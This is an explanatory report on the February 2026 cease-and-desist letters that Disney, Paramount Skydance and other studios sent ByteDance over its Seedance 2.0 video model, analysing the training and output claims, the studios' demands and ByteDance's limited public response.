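# The Disney and Paramount Skydance cease-and-desist letters to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0

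## What was Seedance 2.0, and what happened in the week it was launched?

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generates video clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released it in China in February 2026. Within days, users were posting clips of Hollywood characters and film stars on social media, and the Walt Disney Company and Paramount Skydance had sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. These are private demands to stop an alleged violation of the law. The studios alleged that ByteDance had copied their films and series to train the model (the training claim) and that the model's clips copied their characters and scenes (the output claim). ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. In August 2026, it reached an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the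 trade body of the major Hollywood studios.

### ByteDance and its video model

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012, and Liang is now its chief executive. Besides TikTok, the company runs the AI assistant Doubao, the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), and Jimeng (Dreamina in English), a platform for making images and video. ByteDance put Seedance 2.0 directly into these consumer products, which is part of why the studios reacted so fast.

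A user can type a description and get a clip back, as with earlier video generators, but Seedance 2.0 stands out for the range of other material it accepts. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), one request can combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as reference inputs, which the model imitates or edits. In one of the company's examples, the user uploads a storyboard, a character, a setting and some props as four separate images and asks for a 15-second film that combines them. The model can also copy camera movement or action from an uploaded video, change a character in existing footage, or continue a scene beyond the end of the footage.

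Seedance 2.0 generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds at up to 720p, according to ByteDance Seed's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026). A clip can contain several shots and comes with speech, music and sound effects. The ByteDance team acknowledges flaws, including distorted audio and poor lip movement when several people speak. The team also ranks the model first on its own benchmark, which is weak evidence because the company is grading its own product. Better evidence comes from Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous clips side by side and vote for the one they prefer. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video ranking with a preliminary score of 1450, ahead of a version of Google's Veo 3.1 at 1371. Such a gap is usually taken to mean that the higher-ranked model would win about 61 of every 100 comparisons between the two.

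Seedance 2.0 was available only in China "for now", the Associated Press reported on 16 February in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026). ByteDance planned to release the model to Jianying users in China first and to CapCut users in other countries later, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Hollywood isn't happy about the new Seedance 2.0 video generator*.

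### From test release to official launch

ByteDance released the model twice in one week, which explains some of the confusion over dates. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that a test version appeared on Jimeng on Saturday 7 February. Asia Society's *China 5*, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, gives the same date. China Daily's *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* (Cheng, 2026) gives the day as Sunday. The earlier date looks right, since at least one user's post about the model on X is dated 7 February. That user wrote that a business partner had spent a day failing to get an effect that Seedance 2.0 produced in five minutes.

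Reports differ on how many people had access that weekend. Sixth Tone calls it open testing, whereas the South China Morning Post, as relayed in PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026), reported that only a few select users of Jimeng had access. News of the model spread quickly, and shares in several Chinese technology companies rose on Monday 9 February. On the same day, Pan Tianhong, who founded the Chinese tech outlet Media Storm, posted a video in which the tool recreated Pan's voice and office from a single photograph, and called the results "terrifying". Jimeng soon restricted the use of real people's photographs as reference inputs.

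Screen Daily reported that the official launch followed on Thursday 12 February, through Dreamina and Doubao. By then the topic had drawn more than 70 million views on the Chinese social network Weibo. Some of the first complaints came from outside the United States. Clips of the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow in invented fight scenes had been circulating, and Sixth Tone reported that his agent had publicly asked whether they were infringing.

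### The Cruise and Pitt clip

The clip that made Seedance 2.0 famous outside China came from Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director. It shows convincing imitations of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop for 15 seconds. Robinson posted it on X and described it as "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2". Kotaku (2026) says he posted it on 10 February, but the post embedded in the article is dated 11 February; a difference in time zones would explain that. Both dates were before the official launch, so Robinson must have had access to the test version.

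The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) quotes the clip's dialogue, in which Pitt's character accuses Cruise's of killing the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and Cruise's replies that Epstein knew too much about "our Russia operations". Robinson told the newspaper that the clip was a "dumb joke", but few in Hollywood took it as one. Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, responded, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." In later posts collected by Deseret News, Reese predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from a studio release, and added that the clip was frightening because of its professional finish.

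Some writers doubted that a two-line prompt alone had produced the video. Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, wrote that Seedance's website had green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography, used as source material for an anime-style demonstration. Peterson also noticed that none of the punches land, as in a staged fight, and that the camera moves in a way that AI generators usually handle badly. Peterson inferred that the model had been given stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces as well as the two lines of text. Kotaku largely accepted the argument and said the claimed leap in technology was probably "snake oil". The A.V. Club was also persuaded, in *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI*, although its writer could not find the stunt footage on the site, where many links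 did not work. Robinson repeated the original account to The Times the following month.

Peterson's side-by-side comparison is decent evidence that the choreography had a source, but much weaker support for the "snake oil" charge. ByteDance advertises that the model can copy action from a video and faces from photographs, and a short prompt can accompany uploaded footage, so Robinson's remark and Peterson's finding could both be accurate. The later Arena votes also make it hard to argue that the model could do little from text alone. Cruise and Pitt took no part in either version, and The Ankler's *When Pitt Fought Cruise* says that "No agents negotiated likeness rights," so how the video was made hardly matters for them.

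### Hollywood responds

The studios could also object to clips that circulated that week and reworked *Shrek*, *Titanic*, *Seinfeld* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) described others that showed Spider-Man fighting Captain America or gave *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things* new endings.

On 12 February, the day of the official launch, MPA chairman and chief executive Charles Rivkin accused the service of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale" in "a single day". He said that it operated "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" and called on ByteDance to stop at once. Press accounts disagree about the date of his statement. Ortutay places it on a Tuesday, which would be 10 February, two days before the launch, but the release itself is dated Thursday, 12 February (Motion Picture Association, 2026). Rivkin's "single day" evidently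 counts from the official launch, since testers had been making clips for five days by then.

Rivkin's statement is about copyrighted works and doesn't mention actors or the Cruise and Pitt clip, though several outlets presented it as a reply to the clip. The MPA did not send a cease-and-desist letter until 20 February, after individual studios had written to ByteDance. It was the association's first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter* (2026).

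On Friday 13 February the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which represents more than 160,000 performers and media professionals, said it stood with the studios in condemning "blatant infringement", a phrase Paramount's lawyers also used a day later. The union also objected to "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses", which it said undercut performers' ability to earn a living. Contract talks gave it a further reason to speak up. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* reports that the union was negotiating with the film and television producers to replace a contract due to expire at the end of June, and that protection against AI was among its priorities.

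The Human Artistry Campaign went further the same day, calling the launch "an attack on every creator around the world" and urging the authorities to use "every legal tool at their disposal" against what it called wholesale theft. The campaign is a coalition of dozens of creative groups, including SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America, so its statement is not wholly independent of the union's. In a third statement that Friday, the Copyright Alliance (2026) complained of "zero copyright guardrails". Jimeng's early limit does not contradict this, because it applied to photographs of real people, not fictional characters.

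Disney also sent its letter on the 13th, to ByteDance's global general counsel, John Rogovin. It concerned the use of characters from *Star Wars*, Marvel and other franchises in training the model and in its clips. Paramount sent its letter to Liang Rubo and made similar allegations about its own properties. An Indian entertainment report (Das, in *ByteDance Pledges Curbs On Seedance 2.0 After Paramount And Disney's Legal Threat*) dates Paramount's letter to Saturday 14 February, one week after the test release.

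### What a cease-and-desist letter does

A cease-and-desist letter is private correspondence written by the sender's lawyers, usually with a threat to sue. The sender chooses the examples, and no judge has weighed the evidence or found that anyone broke the law. The recipient has no legal duty to reply, and silence is not an admission. The sender does not have to publish the letter. The public knows of these two because Axios obtained a copy of Disney's and TheWrap saw Paramount's.

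The letter is legally useful because it creates a dated record that the recipient knew of the complaint. If the sender later sues and shows that the copying continued after the letter, a court can treat the warning as evidence of wilful (knowing or reckless) infringement, for which American law allows higher damages. Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, had this in view when he called the alleged copying "willful" and said that it had continued over Disney's "well-publicized objections", which implies that ByteDance knew of those objections before it received the letter.

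Many such letters never lead to a trial, and Disney has had disputes with AI companies both in and out of court. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news of the ByteDance letter, lists several cases. Disney wrote to the chatbot company Character.AI in September 2025, and the company changed how it used Disney's characters. It wrote to Google in December, and Google reportedly took down dozens of AI-generated videos soon afterwards. Disney and NBCUniversal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and later sued the Chinese firm MiniMax together with Warner Bros. Discovery. ByteDance therefore had reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, and some reason to expect that changing the service might avert one.

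### Characters, faces and voices

Press coverage that week often ran two complaints together, and they rest on different rights, which usually belong to different people.

Copyright protects creative works such as films, drawings and scripts. In American law it can also protect a fictional character that is distinctive enough. The owner, typically a studio, controls who may copy the character or make derivative works, which are new works based on the existing one. Copyright does not cover an actor's face or the natural sound of a voice, because these are not creative works. An actor's main protection is the right of publicity, which lets people object to the unauthorised commercial use of their name, image or voice. In the United States this right comes largely from state law and varies by state.

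In its 2025 deal with OpenAI, Disney agreed to make its characters available for AI video and images, but the deal left out the actors who portray or voice them, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist, Claiming Seedance AI Tool Is ‘Hijacking’ Trademarked*. Owning a character did not give Disney the right to license its performers' faces and voices. Some of the Seedance clips involve both kinds of rights. One showed Elijah Wood as Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, and to make it lawfully in the United States, a producer would ordinarily want permission from both the owner of the film rights and Wood.

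Cruise and Pitt have the most direct complaint about the clip of them, because it uses their likenesses and neither man plays a recognisable film character. Neither had commented publicly by 16 February, according to The New Daily (2026). A studio's copyright does not cover an actor's likeness, so a copyright claim over the clip would need another basis. It could come, for instance, from whoever shot the stunt footage, if Peterson is right about it, or from a studio that could show ByteDance had trained the model on its films.

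In their letters, the studios mostly avoid the issue of actors' likenesses. Disney's examples include Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu (the puppet known as Baby Yoda) and Peter Griffin of *Family Guy*, who are all masked, puppets or drawn. Most of the titles on Paramount's list, as given in TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*, are best known as animation, such as *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *South Park* and *Dora the Explorer*, though the list also includes *Star Trek* and *The Godfather*. A complaint about a cartoon character doesn't involve an actor's face, and the studio can bring it in its own name.

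## What did Disney and Paramount accuse ByteDance of, and what did they demand?

Disney and Paramount both made the training claim and the output claim. Disney's lawyer focused on clips of Disney characters that people had posted in the few days since Seedance 2.0 appeared. Paramount's lawyer complained about two ByteDance products, made trademark as well as copyright claims, and set out two numbered demands. Within a week, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix, Sony Pictures and the MPA each sent a letter too. By then ByteDance had promised better safeguards, and they attacked that promise as well as the clips.

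### Disney's letter

David Singer, the outside lawyer who wrote for Disney on Friday 13 February, is a partner at the firm Jenner & Block. Singer addressed the letter to John Rogovin, ByteDance's global general counsel, so this was one lawyer writing to another. The central accusation, as Axios reported it, was that ByteDance had pre-packaged Seedance with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters" and had treated them like "free public domain clip art". (Copyright does not protect works in the public domain, so anyone may copy them.)

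"Pirated library" could mean a collection of Disney films that ByteDance copied to train the model, or a stock of characters that the finished product can put into clips. Journalists without a copy of the letter paraphrased the passage differently. Das wrote that ByteDance had given Seedance access to the library, which sounds like training data. Resonate's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* (2026) describes Seedance as "hosting" it, and MediaNews4U's *Paramount Skydance issues cease-and-desist to ByteDance over alleged Seedance AI IP violations* (2026) describes the platforms as "distributing" it, which sounds like a complaint about a pirate website. "Pre-packaged" is the best attested version. Axios, which had a copy of the letter, used the word, and so did Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, in a report that ran in The Jerusalem Post. It also makes the most sense as an accusation,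 since it would mean that ByteDance copied the characters while building the model and then shipped a product that could already draw them.

The published sentences from Singer's letter are nearly all about Seedance's output. Singer wrote that ByteDance was "hijacking" the characters by "reproducing, distributing, and creating derivative works featuring those characters". This wording follows American copyright law, which gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to copy it, distribute copies and make derivative works. Singer attributed all of these acts to ByteDance, although users had written the prompts and posted the clips.

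The training claim is less well documented. Axios reported that Disney accused ByteDance of using its works "to train and develop" the model without compensation, and Reuters, which had separate access, cited a source who described the same allegation. But none of the sentences they quote from the letter contains the word "train", and neither outlet explains how Singer supported the claim. Singer may have had only the clips as evidence.

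Singer did supply evidence for the output claim. Axios described "a slew of examples", though it did not say how many clips he listed, and said that Disney pointed to users' public posts to show how far the clips had spread. Singer called them "just the tip of the iceberg". He was guessing about what else existed, but the guess was fair because the model had been out for less than a week.

In the published passages of its letter, Disney relied only on copyright. The headline of TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* refers to "trademarked characters", but the passages quoted in the article concern copyright. Disney may have raised trademarks elsewhere in the letter.

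Disney's demands are the least documented part of the letters. Neither Axios nor Reuters' source listed any. Disney's cease-and-desist letter would have told ByteDance to stop, but it is unclear whether Disney wanted filters, deletion of clips, a new model trained without its films, or money. In later articles, TheWrap reported that Disney and the other studios had demanded guardrails and wanted ByteDance to remove the ability to make clips of their characters. Those summaries cover several letters in a single sentence, so they are poor evidence of Disney's own terms.

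### Paramount's letter

Gabriel Miller, Paramount Skydance's head of intellectual property, wrote to ByteDance chief executive Liang Rubo the next day. The letter covered Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, which it called the "Seed Platforms". According to Das, Miller wrote that the platforms had "repeatedly infringed" the seven properties listed in the table below.

Paramount also alleged a longer history of infringement than Disney did. In a passage that Resonate quotes, Miller wrote that since the release of Seedance 2.0 ByteDance's infringement appeared "not only to be continuing but becoming more prevalent". That would mean the copying began before February, with Seedream or an earlier version of Seedance. The published passages contain no dates or examples from that earlier period, so nobody outside the two companies can check the claim. It could matter a good deal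 to Paramount, because ByteDance would find it harder to blame a long-running practice on one hurried launch.

Miller wrote that the platforms' output was "often indistinguishable, both visually and audibly" from Paramount's own content. "Audibly" can only refer to Seedance, since Seedream makes still images. This mention of sound is the closest either studio's published text comes to the actors' side of the dispute, because a clip that reproduces SpongeBob's voice imitates a performer as well as a drawing. Paramount was complaining about its own rights, though, not the performer's.

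Singer's quoted sentences mention only copyright, but Miller also invoked "trademark law, and the law of unfair competition (among other doctrines)". A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows customers who made a product, and a well-known character can serve as one. Trademark owners usually complain that people will be confused about where something came from. Unfair competition is a looser family of rules against misleading business conduct. If a clip of Dora is indistinguishable from the series, viewers may think that Paramount made or approved it, which would be a legal wrong even if the clip copied no particular scene. On copyright, Miller also went slightly further than Disney's published text by objecting to the "public performance" of the clips. This means showing them to the public, which is another of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

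In a passage that TheWrap printed, Miller called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained its models on Paramount's intellectual property, and added that Paramount had not consented and that the training broke the law. The word "self-evident" suggests that Miller inferred this from the clips, since a lawyer who had a list of ByteDance's training files would presumably have mentioned it. The reliability of such an inference is a technical question, which Paramount's published text does not discuss.

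Miller demanded that ByteDance do two things "immediately". The first was to prevent further violations by ensuring that Paramount's content "is not used or created by ByteDance or the Seed Platforms going forward". "Used" is broad enough to cover training, and "created" covers the clips. TheWrap, which saw the letter, also understood the demand this way. The second was to remove "all infringing instances" of Paramount's content from ByteDance's "platforms and systems".

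That second demand can be read narrowly or broadly. TheWrap read it narrowly, as requiring ByteDance to take down pictures and videos that its tools had already made. On the broad reading, "systems" also includes any copies of Paramount's films and series in ByteDance's training data. Even if ByteDance deleted those copies, its model could still draw SpongeBob, because deleting training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Preventing that would require retraining or otherwise changing the model, or adding a filter around it. Miller's published sentences don't ask for retraining, a list of the training data or payment.

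The two letters compare as follows.

| | Disney | Paramount Skydance |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 13 February 2026 | Saturday 14 February 2026 |
| Sender | David Singer, outside lawyer at Jenner & Block | Gabriel Miller, head of intellectual property |
| Addressee | John Rogovin, global general counsel | Liang Rubo, chief executive |
| Products | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance and Seedream |
| Works or characters named | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin and others | *Star Trek*, *The Godfather*, *South Park*, *Dora the Explorer*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* |
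| Evidence | Example clips and users' public posts | Seven titles; no individual clips reported |
| Training claim | Public only in paraphrase | Training on Paramount's works is "self-evident" |
| Output claim | ByteDance reproduces and distributes the characters and makes derivative works | Output is "often indistinguishable" from the originals |
| Legal basis | Copyright, with wilful infringement alleged | Copyright, trademark, unfair competition and "other doctrines" |
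| Demands | To stop; no detailed list is public | Stop using and creating Paramount's content; remove infringing material |
| Deadline | None reported | "Immediately"; no date reported |
| Newsrooms that saw the letter | Axios | TheWrap and Variety |

### How much of the two letters is public

Neither letter appears to be public in full. Axios quoted fewer than 100 words of Disney's, and TheWrap and Resonate repeated the same sentences. Almost everything publicly known about Singer's wording therefore comes from Axios's copy, with Reuters' source as a partial check.

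Paramount's letter is better covered because Variety also obtained a copy, according to MediaNews4U. The "self-evident" sentence comes from TheWrap, while the trademark passage and the exact wording of the demands come from Variety's copy, which Das and others relayed. The two accounts overlap on the addressee, the seven titles and the gist of the demands, and they agree on all three.

The biggest gap in the public record is the clips Disney gave as examples. Written descriptions are not enough for an outsider to judge how closely the clips match the films, or to see whether a user had first uploaded a picture of the character, which the clips themselves could perhaps show. The letters have generally been kept private, but Business Insider seems to have published Netflix's later one, judging by the headline preserved in Briefly's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video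 tool*. The MPA's web page *Defending Creators* lists Axios and Variety reports about the MPA's own letter but doesn't include a copy of it.

### Who first wrote "blatant infringement"?

As far as the published record shows, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA used the phrase first, a day before Miller, the first studio lawyer known to have used it. Warner Bros. followed on 17 February, and on 20 February the MPA wrote of content that "blatantly infringes" its members' copyrights. The phrase is common in copyright disputes, so they may not have borrowed it from one another.

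The phrase published from Disney's letter is "virtual smash-and-grab", not "blatant infringement". The mix-up came from articles that described several letters at once. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) said Disney and Paramount both urged an end to "allegedly vast and blatant infringement", in the reporter's own words. TechRadar's *We will not stand by and watch* put both phrases in quotation marks and attributed them to the executives jointly, so a reader could easily credit either studio with either phrase. Reuters separated the two and attributed "blatant infringement" to Paramount. Singer could have used the words in an unpublished part of Disney's letter, but nobody has reported it.

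### The later letters blamed ByteDance rather than its users

In a statement to the BBC on Sunday 15 February, ByteDance promised to prevent the unauthorised use of intellectual property "by users". This wording suggested that users were at fault, and lawyers at Warner Bros. Discovery objected to that idea two days later.

Wayne Smith, an executive vice president in Warner's legal department, wrote to Rogovin on 17 February that users were "not the ones at the root cause of the infringement", according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*. Smith said users were building on what ByteDance had already done, because Seedance "comes pre-loaded" with Warner's characters, which he called "a deliberate design choice by ByteDance". The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters* lists the characters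 and series as Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*.

Smith's argument matters because under American law a company is liable for direct infringement if it does the copying itself. If its users do the copying, the studio has to prove secondary liability, which means showing that the company was responsible for their copying. The term "pre-loaded" is an attempt to make this a case of direct infringement. Like Singer's "pirated library", it combines the training claim and the output claim, on the reasoning that ByteDance's training put the characters in the product and the product can therefore output them.

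Rogovin had been general counsel of Warner Bros. before joining ByteDance, and Smith told him that the company was now infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". The remark was personal, but it also has a legal use, because ByteDance would find it hard to argue that its chief lawyer did not know that Warner Bros. owned Batman.

Netflix, which wrote the same day, provided the most useful evidence of ByteDance's own conduct. Its director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, complained of clips based on *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game* and *Bridgerton*, and reportedly gave more detail than the other studios. She said the *Bridgerton* clips, for example, reproduced "specific, narratively important costumes", including the silver gown that the character Sophie Baek wears. TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*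 reports that she also accused ByteDance of promoting this content under a *Bridgerton* hashtag through official accounts such as @BytePlusGlobal. BytePlus is the ByteDance business that sells technology to other companies. If LeMoine was right, ByteDance staff had seen the clips, knew which series they imitated and used them as advertising, which makes it much harder to blame users than if the clips had appeared only on strangers' accounts.

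The MPA made the same argument on behalf of the whole industry on Friday 20 February. Davies, in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, reports that the association directly rejected ByteDance's talk of users. The MPA wrote that "ByteDance itself" had trained the model on members' works without consent, which it called "a necessary first step" towards the infringing output, and that ByteDance had reproduced and distributed the content "by its own conduct". It summed up its position by calling infringement a "feature, not a bug", meaning that it was intended.

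The claim that ByteDance acted intentionally is the weakest part of these letters as published. Smith and the MPA's lawyers could see that the model made Batman and that nothing stopped it. ByteDance could have decided to use Hollywood characters to sell its product, but the evidence fits equally well with a company that trained on a very large collection of video and gave too little thought to what was in it. Telling the two apart would take internal documents, which a studio usually gets only by suing. LeMoine's promotional posts are the only published evidence that favours the first explanation.

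Sony and the MPA were also careful not to state as fact that Seedance had made the clips. Jill Ratner, Sony Pictures' general counsel, referred to "infringing outputs reportedly generated by the model", according to TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*. The MPA, quoted by Axios, wrote of videos "publicly attributed to Seedance". Both had evidently been collecting posts from social media, where the person posting a clip chooses its label. No published passage from any of the letters describes a studio entering its own prompts and recording the results, which would have been firmer proof. That may be partly because the model was officially available only in China at the time.

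### Late safeguards as an argument for wilfulness

ByteDance's promise of stronger safeguards gave the studios another argument. Smith called the promise "a promising indication that we may resolve this dispute business to business", but also asked why guardrails that ByteDance could add "so quickly and easily" were missing at release.

Smith's question is a good one, but it assumes that the safeguards were easy to add, and as of 17 February ByteDance had announced them without describing them. Jimeng had restricted photographs of real people the week before, soon after the test release, so ByteDance could evidently change what the service accepted at short notice. This gives Smith's view only limited support, because refusing a photograph of a face is simpler than recognising every character in a studio's catalogue. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine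 built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports that Warner also described a pattern in which AI companies infringe first for the publicity and add protections once lawyers write to them.

Sony wrote on Wednesday 18 February. Lokmat Times' *Sony Pictures joins protest against Seedance 2.0 after 'Breaking Bad' AI clips* quotes Ratner as saying that, given the outputs and the "complete lack of observable copyright guardrails at launch", Sony "can only conclude that ByteDance's infringements are willful". "Can only" is too strong, since a company may also leave out filters through haste, though a lawyer could call that haste reckless, which would be enough to show willfulness. Ratner added that Sony would not accept "delayed or half-baked measures".

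Disney and Paramount could not have made this argument in the same form, because they wrote before ByteDance had promised anything.

### From "stop" to itemised demands

Over the week the studios' demands became more specific. TheWrap lists four from Netflix, which told ByteDance to "cease generative output", take down infringing material, account for every infringement and cut off other companies' access to the model. The first presumably meant output based on Netflix's works, although read literally it would require switching the service off. The third was new, at least among the demands that reporters have described. Studios can find only publicly posted clips, but ByteDance's own records should show what users asked for and what the model produced, so a full account would have given Netflix evidence for a lawsuit. The fourth concerned other businesses that might build Seedance into their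 products. The Decoder gives 24 February as the planned date for opening the model to outside developers, so LeMoine was asking ByteDance to end third-party access just as it was preparing to expand it.

LeMoine also threatened "immediate litigation", and TheWrap describes Netflix as the first studio to threaten a lawsuit directly. Das had written earlier that Disney and the MPA "threatened legal action", but neither party's published words from that time contain an explicit threat to sue. Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit* reports that Netflix gave ByteDance three days to respond, while TheWrap gives the deadline only as "later this week".

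That Particle.news article also contains the only itemised account of Warner's demands, but it is a machine-written summary and deserves some caution. According to the summary, Warner ordered ByteDance to stop training on its works, identify the datasets it had used, block the sharing of infringing clips and deal with any licences it had granted to third parties. If the summary is right about the datasets, Warner wanted ByteDance to disclose the evidence on which the training claim depends, whereas Paramount had simply called the matter self-evident.

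Ratner also reportedly told ByteDance to remove Sony's works from its training data immediately, including *Breaking Bad* and the animated *Spider-Verse* films. Sony and Disney were both complaining about Spider-Man. Disney's Marvel owns the character, while Sony holds the film rights and the copyright in its own films, so a single clip could infringe the rights of both.

The letters also share some language. LeMoine wrote that Netflix would not let ByteDance treat its works as "free, public domain clip art". Singer had used the same phrase, without the comma, and Axios had published it four days earlier.

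The MPA formally asked for less than Netflix did, but its request could be checked. Its lawyers wrote to Rogovin that they needed "far more than general statements", and they wanted written confirmation by 27 February of the specific steps ByteDance had taken. Particle.news' *MPA Sets Feb. 27 Deadline as Studios Escalate Fight*, another machine-written summary, adds that the association demanded an end to training on its members' works, and that the letter went to ByteDance's office in Culver City, California. In March, two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, went further than any of the studios. They wrote to Liang Rubo that ByteDance must shut Seedance 2.0 down and "excise unlicensed intellectual property from its data holdings", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, published by Senator Blackburn's office.

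### Did Universal write separately?

There is no sign that NBCUniversal had sent a letter by 20 February. When the MPA sent its own that day, Axios reported that Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures had already done so. Lokmat Times also counts Sony as the fifth studio. TechRadar had asked shortly before whether NBCUniversal would join them.

Universal had grounds to complain. Users had reworked *Shrek*, which belongs to its DreamWorks Animation studio, in the first week, and Particle.news lists the film among the examples of infringement that the studios cited. NBCUniversal was also already suing Midjourney and MiniMax alongside Disney. Universal most likely sent no letter of its own because it left the matter to the Motion Picture Association, whose members include Universal and the five studios that had written. Amazon, whose Prime Video and MGM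 studios make up the remaining member, is also missing from Axios' list. The MPA described its letter as a "collective industry response", so both companies had a complaint on record with ByteDance without writing separately.

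## How did ByteDance answer, and did the clips come from testing?

ByteDance answered the studios publicly in a two-sentence statement that it gave to news organisations on 15 and 16 February 2026. One news site also quotes the company as saying the clips came from pre-launch testing. That is true of the most famous clip, but it does not explain why people could still make clips of studio characters after the launch, or how the model learned to draw them.

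### The statement of 15 and 16 February

ByteDance seems to have told the BBC first that it would strengthen its safeguards. An early Reuters report, carried by Shepparton News in Australia, says ByteDance gave the BBC this statement on Sunday 15 February and had not yet answered Reuters. AFP also received the statement on Sunday, according to its report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Reuters had its own copy by Monday, when CNBC also reported the statement. The BBC's article, reprinted by Graphic Online as *ByteDance to curb AI video app after Disney legal threat*, dates the reply to Monday. But Reuters had already cited the BBC for a Sunday reply, so Sunday is probably right, and Monday may reflect the time in Beijing or a later update.

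The wording hardly varies between outlets, so ByteDance was evidently sending out one prepared text. By then, Disney and Paramount had sent their letters, and the MPA and the actors' union had condemned the service. Japan's minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, had also announced an investigation on Friday 13 February after clips of anime and manga characters appeared online. Ars Technica quotes Onoda as saying that Japan could not "overlook a situation in which content is being used" without the copyright holder's permission.

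ByteDance said in the first sentence of its response that it "respects intellectual property rights" and had "heard the concerns regarding Seedance 2.0". It did not say that the concerns were justified, that it had a licence for any studio's work, or that it did not legally need one.

In the second sentence of its statement, ByteDance said it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" as it worked to prevent "the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness by users". The word "current" implies that some safeguards already existed. ByteDance had earlier told the BBC about one, a pause on uploading images of real people.

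The word "likeness" in ByteDance's response addressed the actors' complaint, which the studios mostly left out of their letters. The phrase "by users" helped ByteDance more because it presented the company as the one preventing misuse, and studios attacked the phrase in later letters for that reason.

ByteDance had not promised to withdraw anything, and a company can strengthen its safeguards while keeping the product on sale and denying that it broke any law. Some headlines made the statement sound like a bigger concession than it was. The BBC wrote of a pledge to "curb" the tool, and Ars Technica said that ByteDance "backpedals".

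### Questions that ByteDance did not answer

The BBC asked ByteDance for details of the planned safeguards and got no reply. Reuters noted in *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*, published by RTÉ, that the company did not elaborate on its measures. ByteDance also gave no date for them. Three weeks later, the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) still included no explanation from ByteDance of what it would change.

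More importantly, ByteDance's standard statement does not mention training. A spokesperson sent it to Information Age when the magazine asked whether ByteDance had trained the model on copyrighted material (*China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*, 2026). In a passage that Screen Daily printed below ByteDance's reply, Paramount's lawyer had objected to the use of its works both "as inputs trained upon" by the models and "as works that are created by them". ByteDance had replied only to the second objection.

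Lawyers routinely advise companies to say nothing about a matter that may end up in court, whatever the facts are, so this silence is not a confession. Still, a company that had trained only on licensed footage would have had a strong reason to say so that weekend, and ByteDance did not. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article DeepLearning.AI published after Seedance 2.0 reached CapCut, still lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

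ByteDance may have replied to Disney and Paramount more fully in private. If it did, the MPA, the studios' trade body, seems not to have found that reply any more specific, since it complained on 20 February about "general statements".

### Where the testing claim comes from

The claim that the clips came from testing appears in *China delivers another 'DeepSeek moment'*, an undated article from Ynetnews, the English edition of the Israeli news site Ynet. The article quotes a ByteDance statement: "The content that appeared was created during pre-launch testing phases." The statement ByteDance gave to the BBC, AFP and Reuters does not include this claim. Ynetnews does not say who received the statement it quotes or when, so the claim is available only at second hand.

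The exact wording of ByteDance's sentence is doubtful too, because Ynetnews misquotes the MPA. In the MPA's own release, Charles Rivkin accused the service of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works". Ynetnews has "unauthorized use of copyrighted works in the United States", which changes the meaning, because the original refers to American works without specifying where they were used. The rest of the quotation is similarly loose. Somebody probably translated Rivkin's words into Hebrew and then back into English. If ByteDance's sentence was translated the same way, its gist may be right, but specific phrases such as "pre-launch" are unreliable.

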